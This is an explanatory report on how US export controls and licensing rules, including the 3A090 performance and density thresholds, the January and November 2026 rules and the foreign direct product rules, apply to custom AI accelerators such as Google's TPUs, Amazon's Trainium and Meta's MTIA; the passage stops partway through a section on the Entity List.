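# Export controls and national-security review of custom AI accelerator chips

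## Custom AI chips and the basics of export control

A custom AI accelerator is a chip for AI computation that one company commissions for its own data centres. A graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, can be sold to any buyer the law allows. Export controls are a government's rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory, who may receive them and for what use. They affect custom chips because hardly any advanced chip is designed, made and used in a single country. Engineers in California may design a chip that a factory in Taiwan makes, with memory from South Korea, for a data centre in Singapore. United States rules apply to most of these steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has rewritten the rules repeatedly since October 2022 to keep the most powerful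 chips away from companies based in China. Since November 2026 it has also restricted those companies' use of such chips over a network.

### What operators commission, and why

A custom accelerator's operator is the company that runs it in its data centres. Google has the oldest large family of these chips, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA.

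Designing a chip is expensive and takes years, but it can benefit an operator in three ways. A company that runs a few kinds of calculation around the clock can leave out much of what a GPU includes for other uses. It also avoids paying the seller's margin on GPUs. Finally, it doesn't have to wait in line for Nvidia's chips, though it still competes for factory capacity and memory. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) described a global shortage of high-end GPUs that was raising costs and delaying projects.

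Broadcom, the US firm that turns Google's designs into manufacturable chips, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Those TPUs have about as much computing power as two million of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 GPU that analysts often use as a unit of measure. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips reached $16.7 billion in the quarter it reported in September, up 221% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026), though that figure also includes networking chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could "ship significantly more", but he was worried about whether customers' sites would be ready to take the chips (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

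### From architecture to data centre

Suppose a US operator wants to install its own accelerator in Malaysia. Routes vary by chip, but a common one is as follows.

The operator's engineers first decide on the chip's architecture, meaning how it does arithmetic, how much memory sits beside the processor, and how thousands of chips connect. At this stage the design is a set of files on the operator's own servers, and the files do not cross a border unless colleagues abroad work on them.

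Next the files go to a design partner, which turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can manufacture, down to the shapes on every layer of the chip. The partner often adds circuits, such as the fast links between chips. The files can stay in the United States if the partner is Broadcom or Marvell, which are both American, but they go to Taiwan if it is MediaTek. All of these firms depend on specialised design software, so a government can apply pressure by restricting that software before any chip exists. In 2025 BIS told the makers of such software that they needed a licence for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.

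The finished layout goes as data to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced accelerators, and Samsung in South Korea makes some. The design therefore crosses its first border before any chip exists. Over several months, the foundry builds the circuits on silicon wafers, each carrying many copies of the processor. The foundry holds the wafers, but its customer is often the design partner, which buys the chips and resells them to the operator, so a regulator who asks whose chip it is can get two answers.

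The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Much of the world's supply comes from SK Hynix and Samsung, so the stacks are typically shipped from South Korea to Taiwan. There the foundry or a separate packaging company mounts the memory and processor on a shared base, then seals and tests the result. Packaging companies are known in the industry and in US rules as OSATs, short for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test". The Bureau of Industry and Security has controlled certain kinds of HBM as items in their own right since December 2024.

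A contract manufacturer such as Foxconn or Quanta then mounts the packaged chips on circuit boards and builds the boards into servers and racks. It may do this in Taiwan, Mexico, Thailand or the United States, so the chips could cross another border. The racks finally go to the operator's local subsidiary in Malaysia. The chips may never move again, but customers in many countries can use them remotely.

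### The vocabulary of US export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), handles licence applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and investigates breaches. Other parts of government sometimes help draft the rules. The agency's announcement of the newest one, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Like several before it, this is an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately and is opened to public comment afterwards. Comments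 close on 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The regulations cover three kinds of activity. An *export* sends an item out of the United States, and emailing a controlled design file abroad counts. A *reexport* sends an item from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* changes the end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. On the route to Malaysia, sending the layout file from California to Taiwan is an export. The chip's later trips, say from Taiwan to a server plant in Thailand and then to Malaysia, are reexports if US law covers a chip made abroad. It usually does under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to foreign goods that depend on US technology or equipment. If the operator later sells the racks to another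 company in Malaysia, that sale is an in-country transfer.

A *licence* is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether a company needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

The exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which sorts dual-use items under short codes. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and whether a chip belongs there depends largely on its peak computing speed. The exporter also checks the destination, since BIS sorts countries into groups by the concern they raise. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which here includes Hong Kong. The AI chip rules generally treat Macau the same way. Exports of advanced chips to Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries of concern for national security and missile technology respectively, also face licence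 requirements.

The destination alone does not settle the matter. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restates, an exporter also needs a licence to supply a company with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips themselves are going. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore is thus in much the same position as its parent. (The rule speaks of "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term. The chips are the same.)

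Some licence requirements depend on who the recipient is. The *Entity List* names companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to send them items on the control list and, in many cases, other items too. Its weakness has been that it covers only those it names. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Huawei, a Chinese company that was on the list when it sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to close such gaps by extending the controls to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended this affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension", so the rule will take effect again after that date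 unless the agency extends the suspension.

A *licence exception* lets a company carry out a transaction without a licence if it meets conditions set out in the regulations. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covers certain shipments for the development and production of advanced chips. It matters to the supply chain above because parts cross borders several times before a working server is assembled. According to Morrison Foerster, the newest rule keeps this exception.

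Where no exception applies, the regulations also set out how officials should review a licence application. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way. A presumption of denial can prevent a trade altogether, since few companies will plan production around a licence they expect BIS to refuse. The law also forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering or issuing a licence. The Congressional Research Service pointed to this ban after the government agreed in August 2025 to take 15% of the proceeds from licensed chip sales to China.

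### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

- **October 2022:** BIS imposed new controls on advanced computing chips, supercomputer projects and chipmaking equipment destined for China, which the law-firm alert *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarised at the time.
- **November 2023:** the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect and caught chips that sellers had tuned to fall just under the first limits.
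- **2 December 2024:** BIS put 140 more organisations on the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, in a package that Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, describe.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers.
- **16 January 2025:** the foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), set out checks for foundries and packaging companies.
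- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **August 2025:** BIS approved sales to China of two reduced-performance chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.
- **November 2025:** BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year.
- **15 January 2026:** the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.
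- **19 November 2026:** the rule on remote access required licences for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau, added licence requirements for five countries, narrowed the ways round the foundry rule's presumptions and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

### A chip that nobody sells

These rules developed around chips sold on the open market. The Congressional Research Service traces how Nvidia adapted its products to them. After BIS controlled the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. When BIS controlled those as well, Nvidia announced the H20. Each step was visible because a company has to tell potential customers what it is selling. An operator that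 builds a chip only for itself has no reason to make or announce a slower version for China.

The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review only for chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, and it requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify each product's performance. A chip that its operator has never offered for sale appears to fail the availability condition, even if its performance is modest. Such a chip may also have no market price, in which case anyone valuing a shipment for customs or for a penalty has to rely on internal accounts.

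The specifications of custom chips are also harder to verify. Buyers of a GPU expect a data sheet, and reviewers test the product against it. An operator whose own staff will be the only people programming a chip may publish just a few headline figures, or none. The test for 3A090 depends on the kind of technical details a data sheet would contain, so officials and foundries rely largely on what the chip's designer declares.

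Custom chips look safer than GPUs in one respect, because they are hard to use without the operator's own software and racks. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, describing a TPU system as hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking "assembled as a system". Loose TPUs would therefore be worth far less to a smuggler than loose GPUs. The software barrier is weakening, however. Two widely used programs for running AI models, SGLang and vLLM, once needed Google's own framework, JAX, to work on TPUs. New versions work with PyTorch, the framework that much of the field already uses, mostly without rewriting code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (2026). TPUs still depend on special racks and networking,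 which are probably harder to replace.

Custom chips also tend to pass through fewer companies than GPUs. A GPU may go from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and then a buyer, and each seller has a reason to check who the next owner is. An operator's accelerator often goes straight from a contract manufacturer to the operator's own subsidiary. This leaves fewer opportunities for diversion, but it also means no outside seller has a duty to vet the customer. A shipment across a border is still legally an export or reexport, even between two offices of the same company.

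### Google's move into outside supply

This contrast held well for TPUs until 2026. Outsiders could rent them through Google's cloud, but Google kept the hardware. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling TPUs to AI laboratories, financial firms and users of high-performance computing. Ghoshal reported in July that the first deliveries to customers' own data centres took place in the second quarter. The revenue was still small, with more expected in 2027, and Google was keeping most of its TPUs for its own use or its cloud.

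By October Google was calling TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to its cloud revenue growth. Kurian counted more than 100 significant TPU customers, though these start out as users of Google's cloud and many may never own a chip. Hale (2026) reports in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* that Oracle plans to offer TPUs from its own cloud in 2027, the first rival to do so. Meta, which has its own MTIA chips, now also runs TPUs, and does so in its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Google designs those machines and Meta operates them, whereas a single company used to do both.

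The product range is changing to suit customers. Google announced two more TPU systems on 9 November, making four in a year, according to the company's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). In *Puces IA* (2026), the French trade publication LeMagIT judged the two new systems better suited to private data centres than to the cloud. Amazon is also expanding the supply of Trainium, according to the Japanese outlet クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026).

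The recipient's identity matters more under export law now than it did when every TPU went to Google. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided the government receives certain reports. Under this provision, Google can send a controlled TPU to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, and so could Oracle, but a Singaporean bank ordering the same chips has to wait for BIS approval.

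## How a custom chip is measured and classified

Google needs a licence to ship a TPU to a Singaporean bank only because the chip falls under 3A090, the control-list entry for advanced AI chips. Two figures determine whether a chip is covered, its peak arithmetic capacity and how densely the designer has packed that capacity into the silicon. Neither depends on who ordered the chip. A note to the entry lists tensor processing units and application-specific integrated circuits among the devices it covers, so an operator can't argue that a chip made for one company or one task is a different kind of product.

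### Total processing performance

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate and write it D = A × B + C. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) built its measure of a chip's power, total processing performance (TPP), on that step:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

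MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip could in theory complete in a second. The formula doubles this number because chipmakers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Advertised speeds usually include this doubling already, in which case the calculation is the advertised speed times the bit length, without doubling again.

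The bit length is the number of binary digits in the wider of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one, the bit length is 8. The width of the running total, often 32 bits, doesn't count. Most accelerators handle several formats, and the exporter must use the one that gives the highest score. The exporter then adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 TPP with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Many chips double their speed each time the format halves in width, so the choice of format doesn't change their score.

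Makers also advertise a faster "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches when it can skip multiplications by zero. TPP is based on the speed for dense data, where the chip does every multiplication.

The 2022 version of the entry also multiplied speed by bit length, but BIS had not defined "operation". Companies complained that the industry had no standard definition, and BIS agreed that there were several ways to do the calculation. It considered publishing a practitioner's guide, then decided with its technical advisory committee to rewrite the entry instead.

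### Why density replaced bandwidth

The 2022 entry applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia's A800 and H800 were not covered because the company had slowed that connection without changing their arithmetic performance. The 2023 entry has no such condition.

BIS never clearly explained why it removed the bandwidth test from 3A090. In reply to one commenter, it said that it "retains this parameter", but the new text of 3A090 contains no bandwidth figure. A bandwidth test remains in 3A991.p, a less restrictive entry that BIS applies only for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS probably removed the test from 3A090 because it had learned since 2022 that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That would mean chip designers could avoid the control by lowering link speed without losing much training capability.

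A test of arithmetic alone would have left another way round. A buyer could order many small chips, each under the limit, and connect them. BIS gave this as its reason for adding performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. If a designer splits a chip of 8,000 TPP and 800 square millimetres into five equal dies, each die has only 1,600 TPP, but its density is still 10 because its area has shrunk by the same factor. To lower the density, the designer has to use more silicon for the same performance, which makes every chip more expensive.

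Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. These transistors rise above the surface of the silicon, and foundries use them in their more advanced processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) settled several practical points:

- Memory built into the logic die counts, because the exporter must measure the whole die. Many inference chips carry a lot of such memory, and it lowers their density.
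- HBM, which BIS controls separately, does not count, since it is memory rather than logic.
- In a package that combines several small dies, known as chiplets, the exporter adds up the logic chiplets that use non-planar transistors and leaves out the rest.
- If the designer stacks logic on logic, every level counts.

The resulting limits have two tiers. Tier 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more. Tier 3A090.b covers chips from 2,400 up to 4,800 TPP with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips of 1,600 TPP or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For a chip intended for data centres, the paragraphs combine like this:

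| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | outside 3A090 | outside 3A090 | outside 3A090 | outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | outside 3A090 | outside 3A090 | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | outside 3A090 | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

BIS described the chips in the lower tier, 3A090.b, as less powerful but still useful for training large AI systems if the buyer has enough money. The 2023 rule restricted these chips less by creating a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which an exporter could notify BIS of a planned shipment to China and wait 25 days for an objection. Among data-centre chips, only those in 3A090.b were eligible. BIS warned that meeting the technical limits did not guarantee clearance, since it would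 also consider the quantity, the buyer and the intended use.

### Three custom chips worked through

Google puts the peak speed of Ironwood, the TPU it announced in 2025, at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 4,614 by 8 gives a TPP of 36,912, more than seven times the limit of 4,800. Ironwood therefore falls under 3A090.a whatever its density, so its die size isn't needed to classify it. The same is true of most current training accelerators. BIS now also measures whole data centres in TPP, and its remote-access control starts at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 325 Ironwoods.

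The second generation of Meta's MTIA, announced in 2024 and designed mainly to run the models that rank posts and advertisements, falls under 3A090.a because of its density. Meta reported a dense speed of 354 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a die of 421 square millimetres, made in an advanced process. The TPP is 354 × 8, or 2,832, well under the 4,800 threshold, but dividing it by 421 gives a density of about 6.7, which is high enough for 3A090.a. Meta also advertised a sparse speed twice as high. Using that figure by mistake would give a TPP of 5,664, which would put the chip in the same tier because it exceeds 4,800. Under the arithmetic test of 2022 alone, the chip would not have been controlled.

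Google's TPU v4i, an older inference-only chip, is closer to the boundary between 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Google's engineers gave its peak as 138 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 138 × 16, or 2,208. They described its die only as smaller than 400 square millimetres. A die of exactly 400 would have a density of 5.52 and fall in 3A090.b, while a die of about 373 (2,208 ÷ 5.92) or smaller would fall in 3A090.a. 3A090 therefore covers the chip, but Google's description of the die is too imprecise to determine which tier it belongs to, and so whether the 2023 exception would have been available.

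Operators usually ship chips in boards, servers and racks, which have their own entries. A computer or electronic assembly that contains even one 3A090 chip generally falls under 4A090. A company asked BIS to exempt civilian equipment with a single controlled chip, but BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the control by mounting chips on boards. Equipment that already belongs to certain other entries, such as those for encryption, stays there and gets a ".z" label to show that it also meets the AI chip limits.

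### Chips without a data sheet

3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP under 4,800 if the chip is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". BIS added this note to keep the new density limits from gradually covering processors meant for other uses. It is unclear whether a chip that nobody markets qualifies.

An exporter has to show that the chip was neither designed nor marketed for data centres. On the ordinary reading of those words, an accelerator that an operator commissions for its own racks fails this test, because it was designed for a data centre. The lack of marketing only removes one kind of evidence. When BIS explained how to use the 2023 exception, it asked exporters for a data sheet "or other documentation" of how the item was designed and marketed. For a custom chip, the other documentation would be internal design papers, or perhaps the contract with the design partner.

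The phrase could be harder to apply to a chip with two uses. An operator might commission a chip for robots or cars and later install it in its servers. If the chip had a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 6, its original purpose would put it outside 3A090, but its later use would suggest 3A090.a. Because the note refers to design and marketing rather than actual use, the operator's records from the design stage could matter a good deal.

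The formula uses the highest speed that a chip's maker claims in a manual or brochure, but a chip built for internal use may have neither. The exporter then has to work out the theoretical peak from the number of multiplying units and the clock speed, both of which the designer and the design partner know. The foundry can determine the die's area more easily than its speed, because it made the die and can measure it.

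The company making the export, reexport or transfer is responsible for the classification, so the responsible company can change along the supply chain. It may be the foundry when wafers leave Taiwan and the operator when servers leave Thailand. Not all of these companies will have the figures. For notifications under the 2023 exception, BIS told exporters who didn't know a chip's density to authorise the agency to ask the designer or manufacturer directly. BIS added that this would usually be unnecessary because it "will probably have this information". That is plausible for a widely sold GPU, but much less likely for a chip that has never left its operator's data centres.

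A foundry can't easily work out a chip's performance from its design. In explaining the foundry rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design files, and that even with the files it is hard to work out how fast a chip will be. A customer can also have another company combine modest dies into a package that exceeds the limits. BIS therefore requires a foundry or packaging company to presume that an advanced logic chip is in 3A090.a and, as Morrison Foerster describes the presumption, that it is designed or marketed for data centres. The ways to overcome the presumption include a transistor count and depend heavily on who designed the chip. In practice, a custom chip with unpublished specifications is put in the stricter tier when information is missing.

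### The January 2026 route to China

If a chip falls under 3A090, officials normally presume they should refuse a licence to export it to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced case-by-case review for some of these chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can exchange data with its memory chips, both in the same package and elsewhere on the board. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within the limits.

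Ironwood fails because its TPP alone is too high. Trainium3 would pass on Amazon's figures, which give a peak of 2,520 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 20,160 TPP, and a memory bandwidth of 4,900 gigabytes per second. Custom chips can therefore meet the technical conditions, though narrowly. However, BIS wrote the commercial conditions with a seller in mind.

BIS's summary of the rule limits the policy to chips that were "commercially available in the United States" when it published the rule on 15 January 2026. The amended regulation doesn't repeat those words, but it requires the applicant to state how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. An operator that has kept every chip for itself would have to answer zero. It is less clear whether Trainium3 counts as commercially available, because Amazon rents out computing time on it through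 the cloud but doesn't ship the chips to customers. Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres after the cut-off date, so even a TPU on sale today might not qualify unless cloud rental counts as availability.

The volume cap limits the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau to 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the first commercial shipment. The wording seems to imply that the cap would be zero for a chip with no US customers, so the operator could export none, but BIS doesn't discuss this case.

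A design partner such as Broadcom might avoid that result if it resells the chips to the operator and applies for the licence itself. Broadcom could point to hundreds of thousands of units shipped to Google as a US commercial customer, since the text's definition of "customer" does not exclude a company that commissioned the chip. On this reading, the same chip could have a cap of zero if its operator applied and a large one if its design partner did. BIS would probably resist an application that depended on how the companies had arranged the sale, and officials reviewing case by case are free to refuse it.

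Several of the remaining conditions would also be awkward for an operator:

- The applicant must certify that exports will not delay orders from US customers for any of its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve users in the United States. An operator is itself such a user, and most are short of chips.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, on US soil, before export. It has to confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. For a GPU it could use public software. For an internal chip it would need the operator's compilers and perhaps one of its racks.
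- The shipment has to start from the United States. A chip that goes directly from a packaging plant in Taiwan to a buyer in China still faces a presumption of denial, even with identical specifications.
- The Chinese recipient must have security measures and screen remote users, and the applicant must name intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The policy also applies only to users located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, officials would still presume denial. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, which is small relative to the volume of the trade.

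The November 2026 rule appears to have left this policy in place. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes includes no change to how officials review sales to China. The firm does report that BIS restored earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but requiring a licence does not necessarily end case-by-case review. A law firm's summary is weaker evidence than the regulation, so an applicant should confirm the current wording of section 742.6, which contains the policy.

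### Chips built to fit the limits

Designers can aim just below a published threshold, and the table above shows how much they have to give up to do so. A data-centre chip just under 4,800 TPP needs about 811 square millimetres of logic to stay out of 3A090.a, and more than 3,000 to stay out of 3A090 altogether. The second figure is several times the largest die that a foundry can normally print, so the designer would have to spread the arithmetic over several chiplets. A chip just under 2,400 TPP needs only about 750 square millimetres to be outside both tiers, which is a large die but one that foundries routinely make.

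Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and it fell just under two of the rule's limits. Its advertised speed of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. Analysts put its die at 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Nvidia met both limits by using the same large die as the H100 and disabling much of its arithmetic. The H20's memory bandwidth, about 4,000 gigabytes per second, was higher than the standard H100's. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. BIS had imposed this requirement by letter, without changing the thresholds in 3A090.

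An operator that builds chips only for its own use would gain nothing by disabling part of a chip it has paid for. A designer has more reason to do so if it needs a foreign foundry and would be refused a faster chip, or if it sells to operators in China.

The January 2026 rule discourages similar redesigns aimed at its own, higher limits. A chip that a company develops now to score 20,900 TPP was not on sale on 15 January 2026. If the company sells it only in China, the cap is zero, as it is for an internal chip. The applicant must also explain any change to the specifications since the product's launch. A company can still design a chip that falls outside 3A090 and so needs no licence under that entry, but BIS showed with the H20 that it can impose a licence requirement on a particular product by letter.

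### The dispute over peak arithmetic

TPP measures what a chip could do if data always arrived on time. Accelerators can come fairly close to this in training and in reading a long prompt, because they use each piece of data many times. To generate each word or part of a word, however, a model has to read its stored weights, the numbers it learned in training, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight when serving a single user.

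The H20 can do far more arithmetic than it needs to generate text for one user. A model with 80 billion 8-bit weights occupies 80 gigabytes. The H20's memory runs at 4,000 gigabytes per second, so the chip can read the whole model 50 times a second and generate at most 50 pieces of text a second for one user. Each pass takes about 160 billion operations, or 8 trillion a second, which is less than 3% of the 296 trillion 8-bit operations the H20 can do. Operators use more of this capacity by serving many users at once, which lets the chip use each weight several times per reading. Even so, memory often limits speed, and a cut in peak arithmetic may slow an inference chip only slightly.

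The results for custom chips can look perverse. Meta's second-generation MTIA, with a memory bandwidth of about 205 gigabytes per second, falls in the stricter tier of 3A090. The H20 has nearly twenty times that bandwidth but fell outside the entry, even though few people choosing a chip to run a large language model would rank the MTIA above it.

BIS introduced the 2023 limits under a heading about ensuring "ICs for AI training are controlled", and did not claim that they measured inference. Its stated concern was that China would train advanced models with military uses. Density works reasonably well as a measure for training, since training clusters link thousands of chips and a buyer can compensate for small chips by using more of them. But operators commission many of their accelerators mainly for inference, and the limits are the wrong measure for those chips.

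Another complaint is that a measure of arithmetic performance also covers ordinary processors. Graphics cards for games do the same kind of calculation as AI accelerators, and in October 2023 Nvidia told investors that the new rule covered its RTX 4090, a consumer card. BIS had anticipated this problem. It exempted chips under 4,800 TPP that were not meant for data centres, let faster ones use the notification procedure, and asked the public how to exclude more products that posed no concern. Companies had already raised concerns about routers and about programmable chips, which have no fixed speed until someone configures them. BIS replied that it had never intended to control telecommunications equipment. The problem grows with time because consumer chips become faster every few years while the 4,800 TPP limit stays the same.

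The argument for a simple threshold is that companies and officials can check it. A designer can calculate TPP before a chip exists, without choosing a model, a batch of users or a set of software. A test of real inference speed would require all three, and the result would change whenever programmers improved the software. This dependence on software matters more for custom chips than for GPUs, because only the operator has software good enough to show what the chips can do. The operator could therefore understate a chip's speed by submitting poor code. Many commenters on the 2022 rule asked BIS for clearer calculations. One company warned that only a small group of specialists could follow the rule and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade.

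The January 2026 rule suggests a compromise: keep simple peak figures, but use more than one. Memory bandwidth is almost as easy to calculate as TPP, and it accounts for much of the inference performance that TPP doesn't measure. The effect of adding a second figure depends on how the limits combine. In 2022 the control applied only to chips that exceeded both the arithmetic limit and the bandwidth limit, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either one. Under the 2026 rule, a chip must stay below both limits to qualify for the more lenient review, so cutting arithmetic performance while keeping very fast memory is not enough. BIS has applied this approach only to its review of licences for China. Classification under 3A090, which determines whether a company needs a licence at all, still does not take memory speed into account.

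## How US rules reach chips designed or made abroad

Suppose a French company designs an accelerator in Paris, has TSMC make it in Taiwan and installs it in its own data centre in Singapore. The chip never enters the United States, and no American company buys or sells it. Delivering such a chip has still required a US licence since 19 November 2026 if its performance puts it in 3A090.

US export law applies to goods that leave the United States and to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rules extend it to goods whose only link to the United States is the technology, software or equipment used to make them. The regulations contain at least ten such rules, on subjects ranging from satellite parts to shipments for Iran. Two matter most for custom accelerators. One covers advanced chips as a class, and the other covers anything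 made for certain companies on the Entity List.

### The rule for advanced chips

The advanced computing rule is section 734.9(h). Under the BIS text in force in April 2026, a foreign-made item comes under US law if it passes a product test, a production test and a destination test.

The product test covers chips in 3A090, computers and assemblies in 4A090, and the ".z" equipment that contains such chips. It also covers the technology for developing or producing them, so a file containing that technology can meet the test.

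An item can meet the production test in either of two ways. The first is to be the "direct product" of controlled software or technology, meaning that someone used that software or technology to make it. A chip laid out with American design software will often qualify. The second is to come from a factory that is a product of US technology, or that relies on a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine is enough. The machine can be foreign if its maker built it from listed US technology. TSMC and Samsung both depend on American machines for steps such as etching and inspection, so any advanced chip from either company almost certainly meets this test.

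The destination test now excludes almost nothing. It requires "knowledge" that the item is going to "any location worldwide". In these regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, and treats this as a major development.

Technology for producing a mask, wafer or die can come under US rules without meeting the destination test if the company that developed it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. (A mask is the stencil a foundry uses to print one layer of a chip.) If a designer in Shanghai uses American software to lay out a 3A090 chip, its own layout file can therefore come under US law.

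Passing all the tests doesn't by itself mean that anyone needs a licence. It means that US law applies, and the destination and the user then decide the matter. For the chip designed in Paris, the results are as follows, assuming that the data centre doesn't sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies:

| Destination | User | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| France | The French operator | No |
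| Singapore | The French operator | Yes |
| Singapore | A US operator's subsidiary | No, if the supplier files the required reports |
| France | A Chinese group's subsidiary | Yes |
| China | Any company | Yes |

The worldwide scope matters even in the first case, because the chip stays under US law after it reaches France. If the operator later sells it to the Chinese group's French subsidiary, that sale is an in-country transfer and needs a licence.

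A company in the middle of the supply chain may not know which machines made a chip. BIS publishes a model certificate that a supplier can sign to confirm that an item would fall under one of these rules. The certificate is optional, and BIS doesn't accept it as a substitute for the buyer's other checks. BIS can also tell a company in writing that a particular foreign-made item is subject to US law.

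### Footnote 4 of the Entity List

Some companies on the Entity List have a "footnote 4" designation. In October 2023, BIS gave it to 13 Chinese entities for their part in developing advanced chips, according to the National Law Review.

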